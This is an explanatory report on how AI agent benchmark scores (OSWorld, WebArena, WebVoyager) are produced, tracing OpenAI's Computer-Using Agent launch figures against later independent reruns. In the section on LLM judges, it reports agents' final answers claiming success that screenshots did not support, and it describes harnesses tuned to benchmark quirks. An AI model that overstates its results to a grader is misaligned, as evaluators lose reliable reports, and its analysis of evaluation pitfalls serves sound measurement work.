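# Benchmark overfitting in AI agent evaluations and why scores from different labs are hard to compare

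## What an agent benchmark score measures

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it until something stops it. The environment may be a set of websites, a desktop computer or a code repository. Developers usually advertise an agent by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, each with a way to check whether the agent completed it. The score is nearly always a success rate, the share of tasks on which the agent passed the check. For example, OpenAI reported in January 2025 that its Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1% on the OSWorld benchmark.

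An agent benchmark score depends on many factors besides the model, although readers tend to treat it as a property of the model. A single task is enough to show most of these other factors.

### One task from instruction to verdict

OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer work. Epoch AI, a research group that inspected every task in the benchmark, gives an example in which the full instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The agent starts with this instruction and an Ubuntu virtual machine (a simulated Linux computer), where a presentation is already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint.

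According to OSWorld's documentation, each task is a small text file containing the instruction, a list of commands that set up the starting state (such as downloading a file or launching a program), and an entry that names the grading function, the file to inspect and the reference to compare it with. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in the 2024 paper *OSWORLD*, wanted tasks to start in the middle of somebody's work, because that is often when people want help. Their 369 tasks have 302 different starting states.

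Once the machine is ready, the harness controls the test. The harness is all the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the rule for stopping. (Many authors call it a "scaffold".) It sends the model a general prompt, the instruction and a view of the machine, which can be a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text listing of the windows, buttons and menus on the screen), or both. The model replies with a line of Python code that clicks at some pixel or presses some keys. The harness executes the line and sends back the new state of the screen. In their own experiments, Xie and colleagues included only the three most recent pairs of observation and action in each prompt, so by the tenth step the model could no longer see its first moves. Another tester could choose differently and still report an OSWorld score.

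To duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, a person would select their thumbnails and press Duplicate. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes a log of an agent's clumsier run on what looks like the same task in a longer wording. The harness gave the agent extra commands for editing a presentation directly, without the mouse. The agent counted the slides and tried to duplicate the last one, but the command failed because the agent had given an invalid target position. It counted the slides again and repeated the failed command. Then it copied the second-to-last slide, copied the last one, saved the file and ended the run. It completed the task in eight actions, two of them useless.

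An OSWorld run stops when the model outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or reaches the step limit, which is the maximum number of actions allowed per task. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15, which they judged enough for most tasks. With a limit of five, the run above would have ended with one slide copied.

The last piece is the grader, which determines whether the agent did the task. It can be a script, a set of software tests, a language model or a person. OSWorld uses 134 different scripts. After the run, the software that runs the benchmark fetches the finished file from the virtual machine and passes it to the grading function. For slide tasks this is often compare_pptx_files, which *VerificAgent* (2025), a paper on computer-using agents, lists as the grader for 33 tasks. The function compares two presentations by slide, shape, paragraph and line. For the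 task here, the natural reference would be a deck in which someone has already duplicated the two slides correctly.

The script checks only the end state, so, as Epoch AI points out, an agent loses nothing for reaching it by an unusual route. But an agent can score zero if it interprets the instruction sensibly but differently from the reference. The short instruction "Duplicate the last two slides" could mean placing both copies at the end or placing each copy right after its original. Jia and colleagues used longer wording that specifies the order, presumably for that reason. Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns the point on those by saying so.

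The success rate is the average of the verdicts over all tasks. If the agent gets one attempt at each task, this rate is called pass@1, to distinguish it from scores that count a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds.

### The benchmarks in this field

Other benchmarks, such as WebArena, follow the same sequence. WebArena gives the agent a browser and 812 tasks on websites that the tester hosts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes these as clones of six sites, including GitLab, Reddit and Wikipedia, along with a calculator and a scratchpad. One task asks for the addresses of all US international airports within a 60-kilometre drive of Niagara Falls. Scripts check the answers. Because the sites are copies, a redesign of the real Reddit does not change the test.

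WebVoyager's 643 tasks run on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. The usual grader is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Using live sites brings the tasks closer to what a customer would ask for, but the sites change from month to month, and the judge can be wrong.

OSWorld covers office programs, a browser, email, a media player, an image editor and a code editor, and 101 of its tasks involve several applications at once. College students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The benchmark has 369 tasks, but most testers run 361 because eight need a Google Drive account and tend to break during setup. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong team that created and maintains the benchmark, accepts both versions on its *OSWorld* page and asks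 testers to state which they used. The tasks have also changed, most of all in July 2025, when the team fixed about 300 problems that it lists in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Human developers screened the issues to make sure they were solvable. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests grade the result.

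Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line inside an isolated container and a task, such as compiling a program or configuring a server. Test scripts then inspect what the agent left in the container.

### What goes into the number

In compact form:

score = f(model, harness, resources, task version, grader) + chance

"Resources" covers the step limit, the number of attempts and the computing time or money that the tester allows. A gap between two scores can be attributed to the models alone only if everything else in the formula is equal. Steel.dev, a third-party leaderboard that ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first on OSWorld with 86.1% at the end of September 2026, gives a similar warning about its own table. It ranks whole system setups, which can differ in harness, evaluator, attempt budget, tool access and choice of tasks.

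The differences can be large. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, with screenshots alone and got 5.26%. When they added the accessibility tree, the same model scored 12.17%. Had two companies published those figures under two model names, one model would have looked more than twice as good as the other. Nor is there a fixed correction to apply, because Google's Gemini-ProV went the other way, from 5.80% down to 3.48%, with the same extra information. The added tools in the experiments of Jia and colleagues lifted OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%, but Claude 4 Sonnet only from 40.1% to 43.3%. (Those two gains are not quite comparable either, since the o3 figures come from runs of 15 steps and the Claude figures from runs of 50.)

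Even a fair comparison does not show which skill has improved. Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with only a command line, and that in another 30%, scripts can replace much of the pointing and clicking. A model may therefore score higher because it has become better at Python, although most people take OSWorld to be a test of using a mouse.

### Overfitting, contamination and faulty tests

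Nobody buys an agent to duplicate the slides in OSWorld's own presentation. The score matters as an estimate of success on tasks of that kind, and overfitting is what spoils the estimate: gains on a benchmark's own tasks that do not carry over to new tasks of the kind it is meant to represent. As a quantity, it is

overfitting gap = success rate on the benchmark − success rate on fresh tasks from the same intended population

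A 15-point drop, from 60% on the public tasks to 45% on newly written ones, suggests overfitting only if the new tasks are no harder than the old ones. This is difficult to guarantee, but testers can partly account for it by running several agents on both sets and looking for those whose scores drop more than the rest.

Measuring the gap requires a held-out set, which consists of tasks kept from developers so that they cannot tune a system to them. How much these tasks should differ from the rest of the benchmark depends on what the agent is supposed to be good for. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality. For the slide task, a narrow claim can be tested on just another deck. Testing a claim to handle slide editing in practice requires decks in a program whose menus have since moved. A claim to handle office work requires tasks that the benchmark never contained, and a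 claim to general ability requires whole new domains. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined, five had a suitable held-out set, counting those whose designers had only announced one. Seven had no held-out set and no indication that one was planned.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. It can cause overfitting, but a developer can also overfit with an uncontaminated model by writing rules for known tasks into the harness. Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of overfitting the more serious danger for agents. Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table of stored solutions could in principle score 100% on many of these benchmarks. A contaminated model may gain little, because having the sentence about the two slides in its training data does not help it find the right menu.

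A faulty test distorts the score even without any tuning or leak. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, which it considers normal for AI benchmarks. *VerificAgent* describes repairs to reference presentations that did not follow the task instructions. In one, the table text was not in the required red, and another still contained the personal information that the agent was supposed to delete. Grading code can also be misread. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a language model rewrote task instructions to make them clearer, using the grading code as a guide. The function for one image task had "brightness_decrease" in its name, and the model turned a request to brighten a picture into a request to darken it. A human reviewer restored the original meaning.

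Developers can tune an agent to a benchmark's faults. One OSWorld task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader requires noon for both pickup and return, but the instruction doesn't include this requirement. A developer who noticed this could tell the agent to prefer noon, which would raise the score by one task without helping any customer.

A fall in performance on altered tasks does not prove overfitting. Xie and colleagues took 28 OSWorld tasks on which agents did well, with a success rate of about 51%, and moved the application window, shrank it, or cluttered the screen with other programs. Success dropped to between 15% and 37%. Part of that drop may come from having picked tasks where the agents had succeeded. The agents were fragile rather than overfitted, because OSWorld was new and no developer could yet have tuned a model to it.

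### How much is chance

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The choice of tasks is a second source of luck, since a different few hundred tasks of the same kind would have suited the agent a little better or worse. For a success rate p on n independent tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

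For a score of 38.1% on 361 tasks, the standard error is √(0.381 × 0.619 / 361) = 0.0256, or about 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 5 points, in each direction, from 33% to 43%. For a score of 86.1%, the interval is narrower, about plus or minus 3.6 points.

This interval is for the agent's success rate on the wider population of tasks. If a tester reruns the same 361 tasks, the score will usually vary less, because the agent consistently solves some tasks and consistently fails others. The variance between reruns is (p(1 − p) − V)/n, where V is the variance of the agent's success probability from task to task. Suppose an agent always solves 30% of the tasks, solves another 16.2% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its expected score is 38.1%, and the standard error between reruns is only 1.1 points. A developer who gets nearly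 the same score three times has learned that the measurement is repeatable, but much less about how the agent would do on other tasks.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which makes some benchmark scores look more precise than they are. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many are variations on the same request. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be 1.8 points if all 812 tasks were independent, but at least 3.2 points if all tasks from a template succeeded or failed together. Kapoor and colleagues also found that one task can directly affect another. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that does the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail the later ones.

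Published agent scores rarely come with error bars, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect the reason is cost. The full SWE-bench has over 2,000 tasks, and one research team set a limit of $4 per task. At that limit, a single pass could cost more than $8,000. When Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times each, many of the reported scores were higher than the best of the five runs, which would not often happen by chance alone.

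Error bars would not account for faulty tasks in any case. A tenth of 361 tasks is about 36, enough to shift a score by several points in either direction, and rerunning the agent does not remove the error.

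## How OpenAI scored its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025

OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent (CUA) on January 23, 2025. CUA combines the vision of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model, with further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. On the same day, OpenAI made CUA available to US Pro subscribers through Operator, a product that ran it in a browser.

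The launch page, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), compares CUA's success rates on three benchmarks with the best earlier scores:

| Benchmark | CUA | Previous best, universal interface | Previous best, web browsing agents | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

An agent with a universal interface uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, so in principle it can work with any program. Web browsing agents work only in a browser and can use other means, such as reading a page's code. CUA scored far higher than the other universal-interface agents. It led the web browsing agents by one point on WebArena and tied them on WebVoyager.

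OpenAI did not name the rivals in the table. The one on OSWorld is easy to identify because a chart on the same page compares CUA with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other four can probably be identified from their scores, since other developers and researchers had published the same numbers in the months before.

### The rivals in the table

When Anthropic announced Claude's computer use in October 2024, it reported 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when the model had more steps. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the lower score used OSWorld's standard limit of 15 steps, while the higher one used a limit of 50 and an optimized prompt, so the extra steps may not account for the whole seven-point gain. Success on office tasks rose from 7.7% to 17.9%, while success on operating-system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, although that category is so small that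 the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Anthropic published a 95% confidence interval for the 22% score, from 17.8% to 26.2%. The interval for CUA's 38.1% starts at about 33%, so chance does not explain the gap. The step limit explains some of it, because CUA had up to 200 steps per task, four times as many as Claude. OpenAI disclosed this in a chart that plots both models against the number of steps allowed and shows CUA's success rate rising with more steps. OpenAI also used the higher of Anthropic's two scores in its table, 22% rather than 14.9%.

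The 36.2% on WebArena matches the best score in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which ran six language models through one harness on several benchmarks. That score again came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 31.4%.

If this is the score that OpenAI used, it is in the wrong column, because the agent never saw the screen. It read the accessibility tree, in which every button and link has a short code, and clicked an element by giving its code. It could also go straight to a web address with a command. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues withheld screenshots on this benchmark to be fair to models that could not process images.

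The Claude runs also used a general harness, with no tips about WebArena's sites. They averaged 6.8 steps out of a permitted 30, so a higher limit would probably have changed little. WebArena's own grader scored them, using rules to check page contents, addresses and messages, and GPT-3.5 to judge some answers by meaning. The 22-point gap between this agent and CUA therefore reflects differences in the model, the view of the page and, according to OpenAI's own account, the amount of help each agent received.

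The 57.1% likely comes from AWA 1.5, the web agent behind an assistant called Jace. *AWA 1.5 Achieves Breakthrough Performance on WebArena Benchmark* (Głowacki, 2024) reported a score of 57.14%, graded by WebArena's scripts. The agent used both the page's code and screenshots, and it could carry out several actions in a row without looking at the page again. It had a step limit of unstated size, which caused it to fail a couple of tasks.

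The agent also lost points for reasons that had little to do with its skill. The map site in OpenAI's copy of WebArena was broken and did not show location details. The rate limit on the Reddit copy also interfered. OpenAI ran five to ten tasks in parallel to save time, although WebArena tasks are meant to run one after another, and this made a couple of tasks likely to fail. Some answers failed because they did not match the expected text exactly, as when the grader required "123km" and the agent wrote "123 km".

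CUA's 58.1% on the 812 tasks is 472 successes, and AWA 1.5's 57.14% is 464. CUA led by eight tasks, and a working map site might have reversed the order. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a one-point lead is too small to show which agent was better.

Both WebVoyager figures seem to come from one startup, Kura AI. Kura announced a browser agent that scored 87% and said it was 31 points ahead of Claude's computer use demo, which puts Claude at 56%. Kura's agent has a planner, an executor and a critic that debate each action, with varying access to screenshots and page code. The launch post doesn't give a step limit or describe the grader.

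According to Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* leaderboard, which cites Kura, Kura removed 41 of the 643 tasks as invalid or requiring a login, tested its own agent on the remaining 602, and tested Claude on a sample of 50. If so, the 56.0% in OpenAI's table would represent 28 successes in 50 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 70%. Kura was also launching a competing product. CUA's 87.0% is well above that range, but the 31-point margin is a rough figure.

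OpenAI could also have put a higher score in that column. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported 59.1% for an agent that worked mainly from screenshots. The agent's harness drew numbered boxes around the buttons and links and listed the text of each. OpenAI presumably left this agent out because the boxes come from the page's code, but by that standard the BrowserGym agent does not belong in the column either.

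### What OpenAI told the agent

Alongside the launch, OpenAI published a short methods note, *CUA eval extra information* (2025), with example prompts, the sampling settings and the scoring procedure for WebVoyager. Most rivals disclosed less. Kura's and Jace's announcements include no prompts, and Anthropic says in its addendum that it optimized its OSWorld prompt but doesn't explain how. Most of the choices described below are publicly known only from OpenAI's note.

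By default, CUA ran with a limit of 200 steps and a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random a model's output is, and zero makes it nearly repeatable). Every score is pass@1, meaning CUA got one attempt at each task, so OpenAI could not pick the best of several. OpenAI could still have run the whole benchmark many times during development and adjusted the prompts between runs. It does not say how often it did so, and it gives no error bars.

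OpenAI ran CUA in Operator's browser for the two web benchmarks because the model navigates by clicking on the address bar and the back button. CUA had no direct navigation commands, which if anything put it at a disadvantage compared with the BrowserGym agent. Using Operator's browser also kept the test close to the product.

The WebArena prompts gave the agent more help. OpenAI wrote a separate prompt for each website, inspired by the STeP paper, whose agent followed policies that people had written for the same sites. OpenAI says it did this because the model might not know these websites and had to know what form of answer the benchmark expects. The note has examples for five sites: a shop, its administration panel, a map, and the copies of Reddit and GitLab.

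Many of the tips are directions, such as opening Marketing, then User Content, then All Reviews to find all the reviews in the administration panel. One list in the panel looks like a dropdown menu but isn't, so a click only highlights an option. On the Reddit copy, everything a user has posted is at an address ending in the user's name. One example task is to count a certain user's comments that have more downvotes than upvotes, and with this tip the agent can go straight to the right list.

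An employer might well give a new assistant such directions, so 58.1% is a reasonable estimate of the success rate for an agent whose owner has written half a page of notes on each website. It is probably too high for an agent given only an instruction on an unfamiliar site, which is the case that readers of a launch page about a "universal interface" are likely to have in mind.

Other tips explain what the people who wrote the tasks meant:

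- An order counts as "out of delivery" if the shop marks it as "processing".
- A task that mentions the branch "main" often means "master".
- If a place on the map is not well known, the agent should look for it in Pittsburgh.

These tips are almost useless outside WebArena, and whoever first worked them out had presumably read the benchmark's tasks or studied failed runs. Including them overfits the harness to the benchmark, but they do not give the answers, so CUA still had to find the order or the place and do the task.

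The rules on answer format are easier to defend. CUA had to write distances as "5km", with no space, and phone numbers without a country code. It had to answer "N/A" for an impossible task, but give the number if a count came to zero. An agent that finds the right distance and writes "5 km" has done what the user wanted, so the rule only prevents a false failure and makes CUA's score more accurate. But it also makes the comparison with AWA 1.5 less reliable, because that agent had only general rules, such as keeping answers short, and failed tasks because of this kind of space.

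### How much the tips were worth

OpenAI did not publish a WebArena score without the tips, so readers can't tell how much the tips affected the score. The launch page does show that hints mattered to CUA on another task. OpenAI had Operator search Tagvenue, a site for renting event spaces, for a London concert hall that would seat 150 people on a given day for under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. Operator succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request gave an end time as well as a start time and suggested looking in the filters section, and in 3 of 10 without those additions.

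OpenAI presents this pair as an example of tasks on which CUA does well only with detailed hints, though the hints were only a few words long. With ten attempts each, a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time even if the wording made no difference (by Fisher's exact test), and OpenAI chose the example to illustrate a weakness. The pair is decent evidence that CUA was sensitive to hints about a website, but it doesn't show how many of the 58.1 points came from the tips, because WebArena has hundreds of tasks and many may have been easy or too hard for CUA with or without them.

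Another OpenAI trial bears more directly on whether CUA's skill carries over to new software. CUA succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts at following a list of formatting instructions in an online HTML editor. OpenAI's explanation is that CUA struggles with interfaces it rarely encountered in training and makes mistakes when editing text. Neither the launch page nor the evaluation note lists the websites and programs used in training, so outsiders cannot tell which benchmark tasks were familiar to CUA.

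The WebArena setup may have raised the agent's launch score considerably. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on its newer o3 and compared the two versions in a chart that The Decoder reproduced. VentureBeat reported the older version's scores as 38.1% on OSWorld, the same as at launch, and 48.1% on WebArena, ten points lower than at launch. Dropping the website tips could explain the lower score, but so could another change in the test or a misprint.

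### The tips and the dock on OSWorld

For OSWorld, OpenAI gave the agent the same list of tips for every task. It told the agent which of its usual tools were switched off, supplied the login details that some tasks need, and advised copying and pasting where typing might introduce errors. It also told the agent to try to stay on a website that was already open, and to end the run and say so if the task was impossible.

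The list is at most weak evidence of overfitting. None of the tips refers to a particular task, and most would make sense for any desktop computer. The last tip matters for the 30 impossible tasks, but OSWorld's standard prompt has an equivalent. The advice to stay on the open website may partly reflect how OSWorld checks its browser tasks, or it may just be what most users would want.

One instruction separated the tested agent from the one Operator's customers used. OpenAI trained CUA to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or placing an order, and it did so in Operator. In the OSWorld prompt, however, OpenAI told CUA that it had full authority and that nobody would be watching, and in the WebArena prompts it also forbade questions. An automatic test needs something like this because no user is there to reply, but the scores describe an agent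 that never stops to ask.

OpenAI also moved the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left edge of the screen to the right in the virtual machine that OSWorld's creators distribute, because this "improve[d] the performance slightly". OpenAI must have compared the two positions to know this, most likely on OSWorld itself.

Keeping a setting because it raises the test score is a small case of tuning to the test, and it can inflate a score even if the setting does nothing. Suppose the position of the dock makes no difference, and a developer runs the benchmark once with each position and reports the better result. On average that result will be too high by

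σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

where σ is the standard error between reruns. With a σ of 1.1 points, as in the earlier example, the bonus is 0.6 points. With ten useless settings to choose from, it would be 1.7. A fresh run with the chosen setting removes the bonus. OpenAI mentions only the one adjustment, and even several of this size would not come close to explaining a 16-point lead over Claude.

### The missing tasks on WebVoyager

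On WebVoyager, OpenAI gave CUA only the benchmark's questions, so the 87.0% is the hardest of the three scores to attribute to prompt tuning. It is also the highest, but that doesn't show that tips in the prompt are unnecessary, because OpenAI calls most WebVoyager tasks relatively simple. In one example, the agent takes a grammar quiz on the Cambridge Dictionary site and reports its score.

The doubts about this number concern the grader and the list of tasks. In the original experiments, He and colleagues allowed at most 15 steps per task. They relied mainly on human graders because only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed answer, but they also tested GPT-4V as an automatic judge, and it agreed with people 85.3% of the time. OpenAI used the automatic method, with GPT-4o as the judge. If GPT-4o disagreed with people as often as GPT-4V did, it would have graded about 89 of CUA's tasks differently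 than people would, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. CUA is built on GPT-4o's vision, so the agent and the judge might also misread a screenshot in the same way, and the judge would then mark a failed task as a success. OpenAI's note does not include a check of the judge against people.

OpenAI also removed 35 WebVoyager tasks that were broken at the time of its test. That leaves 643 − 35 = 608 tasks, and 87.0% of 608 is 529 successes. Without knowing how CUA would have done on the other 35, one can still put limits on its score for the full set:

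- if every removed task counts as a failure: 529/643 = 82.3%
- if every removed task counts as a success: (529 + 35)/643 = 87.7%

Leaving out broken tasks is good practice, because counting them as failures would penalize an agent for a website's redesign. But the score can depend on how the developer finds them. A developer who looks for broken tasks only among the agent's failures will remove some failures and no lucky passes, which raises the score. Checking all 643 tasks before the test avoids this and treats every agent alike. OpenAI does not say which method it used, and its note does not list the 35 tasks. Neither method is overfitting, because removing tasks changes the score without changing the agent, but it does make the score harder to compare.

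OpenAI warned that earlier WebVoyager results "may not be directly comparable" because they were obtained on different dates and excluded different tasks. However, the launch page shows the two scores of 87.0% side by side and only links to the note containing this warning.

The same arithmetic works for Kura and for Browser Use, an open-source agent for which Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, reported 89.1% on 586 tasks:

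| Agent | Tasks used | Published score | Successes | Possible range on all 643 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUA | 608 | 87.0% | 529 | 82.3% to 87.7% |
| Kura | 602 | 87.0% | 524 | 81.5% to 87.9% |
| Browser Use | 586 | 89.1% | 522 | 81.2% to 90.0% |

Browser Use has a published score two points higher than CUA's but completed seven fewer tasks. These numbers can't show which agent would have done better on the same list of tasks.

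## What other testers found when they ran the same agent

Anyone with access to Operator, or to computer-use-preview in OpenAI's API, could test the agent independently. Three groups published results, all with lower scores than OpenAI's. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks on a new benchmark of live websites and 68.6% on a revised WebVoyager, while OpenAI had reported 87.0% on the original WebVoyager. On OSWorld, computer-use-preview scored 31.3%, compared with 38.1% for CUA at launch.

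Each group changed the tasks, the grader or the step limit that OpenAI had used, and these changes could lower a score even if OpenAI had not tuned its agent to the benchmarks.

### Six agents on 136 websites

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and ran six web agents on it. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller cites one of its medium-difficulty tasks, finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month.

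Most of the tasks come from Mind2Web, an older public collection that crowd workers wrote for real websites. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 themselves. They call a task easy if a person needed at most five steps (83 tasks), medium for six to ten steps (143), and hard for eleven or more (74).

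Xue and colleagues started every run on the task's website and instructed the agent in the prompt not to use Google Search, because they wanted to measure navigation. At least two people graded each run from the instruction, the log of actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success rate | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | none stated |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 50 |
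| SeeAct | 30.7% | 25 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 25 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | none stated |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 25 |

Browser Use's developers had reported 89.1% on WebVoyager, but when other testers ran the agent, it did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E scored within three points of each other, using the same version of GPT-4o in quite different harnesses.

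Operator came first, but it led Claude 3.7 by only 15 tasks (184 against 169). If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so this five-point lead could be due to chance. Operator also ran under looser limits. It had no API, so the testers ran it by hand through OpenAI's website, where its runs often went past 100 screenshots and some took up to 44 minutes. To save money, they stopped Claude 3.7 after 50 steps and switched off its extended reasoning. Claude did better on the easy tasks (90.4% against 83.1%), but on the remaining 217 tasks, the published rates work out to about 53% for Operator and 43% for Claude. One would expect this pattern if the step limit held Claude back, although Operator may simply be better at long tasks.

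The 30-point gap between Operator and the bottom four is far too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the 25-step limit on three of those four.

More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters and sorting. For example, it set the wrong price range or never applied a filter that the task required. This fits OpenAI's Tagvenue example, where one hint was to look in the filters section.

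### Why WebVoyager scores were so high

To see how hard WebVoyager was, Xue and colleagues built a deliberately naive agent. It turns the task into a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. They ran it on 100 WebVoyager tasks and graded the results by hand. It solved 51%.

About half of WebVoyager's tasks require little more than a search engine. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the same agent solved 22%: about half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The sample had a larger share of hard tasks than the full benchmark, but correcting for that raises the figure only to about 23%.

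WebVoyager's grader also inflated scores. It is an LLM judge that looks at all the screenshots from a run and the agent's final answer. When Xue and colleagues applied it to their own recordings, its verdicts matched those of their human graders in 73.9% of cases with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with OpenAI's o4-mini. The judge often erred by accepting claims in an agent's final answer that the screenshots did not support. It also did worse on long runs, which gave it too many screenshots to process.

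With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human graders on Operator's runs was 76.7%. If the judge had been wrong in the other 23.3% of cases in OpenAI's WebVoyager test, and always in the agent's favour, the true success rate would have been 87.0 − 23.3 = 63.7%. This is an extreme case, because some of the errors must have gone against the agent, and Xue and colleagues measured agreement on Online-Mind2Web, where runs are longer than on WebVoyager. On WebVoyager's own tasks, He and colleagues had found 85.3% agreement, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by guessing). The agreement rate in OpenAI's test was probably closer to 85.3%.

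### A stricter judge

Paying people to grade every run is slow and expensive, so Xue and colleagues also wrote a new LLM judge, called WebJudge. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the key requirements in the task, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots with a score of at least 3 go on to the next step.
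3. It reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the log of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge is not given the agent's final answer, so a misleading answer can't affect its verdict. Its instructions are also strict about filters. If the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for under $25, the run fails, even though every result would satisfy the user.

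WebJudge, using o4-mini, agreed with human judgments in 85.7% of cases. It gave Operator a score of 58.3%, only three points below the human score, partly because some of its errors cancelled out. The published rates imply that it failed about 29 runs that people had passed and passed about 20 that people had failed.

The score also depends on which language model the judge uses. WebJudge gave Operator 71.8% with GPT-4o, which differs by 13.5 points from its score with o4-mini. Both scores came from the same 300 recordings and the same basic judging method.

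A judge's accuracy on one benchmark does not carry over to the next. *WebRetriever* (2026) tested four older judges, including WebJudge, on a new set of web tasks and found that their average agreement with people ranged from 55% to 81%. The paper also introduces its own judge, which scored above 90%, so its developers had an interest in the comparison.

### WebVoyager with the rules written down

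In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the WebVoyager benchmark. Two people reviewed all 643 tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, most of which had passed or soon would. Testers usually move such dates into the future, but by different amounts, and a later date can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. Some instructions tell the agent to "book" a hotel when the task is only to find one. Around 15% of the tasks ask for something a language model may already know or can find with a single search, such as the men's 100-metre world record.

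The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Every instruction names a website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script sets the dates in the tasks a fixed number of days ahead. A person may step in to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), and testers may repeat a run after an outage or similar outside problem, but never after the agent's mistake. Two researchers grade each run against written criteria for that task, and they agreed in 95.9% of cases.

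Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks. It completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com figure has a margin of error of about 16 points. Run times ranged from 29 seconds to 23 minutes.

Chance cannot explain an 18-point drop on this many tasks. Harder tasks explain some of it, but probably not all. Even if Operator had passed all of the easy 15% of tasks, and Akkil and colleagues had replaced exactly those tasks with ones it failed, its score would have dropped from 87% to 72%, which is still above 68.6%. The rest of the drop would have to come from the rule about websites, the human graders or other changes. Akkil and colleagues did not run the old judge on the same recordings, which would have shown how much the grading contributed.

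Most of the team work at Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator. However, the developers of Fara-7B, another competing agent, got a similar result. *MolmoWeb* (2026), a paper on an open web agent, repeats their WebVoyager score of 70.9% for computer-use-preview, measured with a limit of 100 steps.

### The OSWorld rerun

In July 2025, XLANG Lab reran many agents on OSWorld after revising its tasks and graders. Testers had been using their own environments and sometimes their own versions of the tasks, which made scores "increasingly opaque and incomparable", so the team wanted one set of results from one platform. For OpenAI's model, the team wrote its own harness using OpenAI's public sample code and documentation.

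Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

OpenAI's CUA no longer led. It scored below even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month after CUA, though the difference is small enough to be chance. XLANG Lab also helped develop one of the competing agents, OpenCUA.

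More steps would probably not have closed the gap with OpenAI's 38.1% in this harness, because the score in the rerun stopped rising after 50 steps. OpenAI had allowed 200, however, and its own chart showed CUA gaining from more steps. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is about seven points and the two runs at 100 steps had a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

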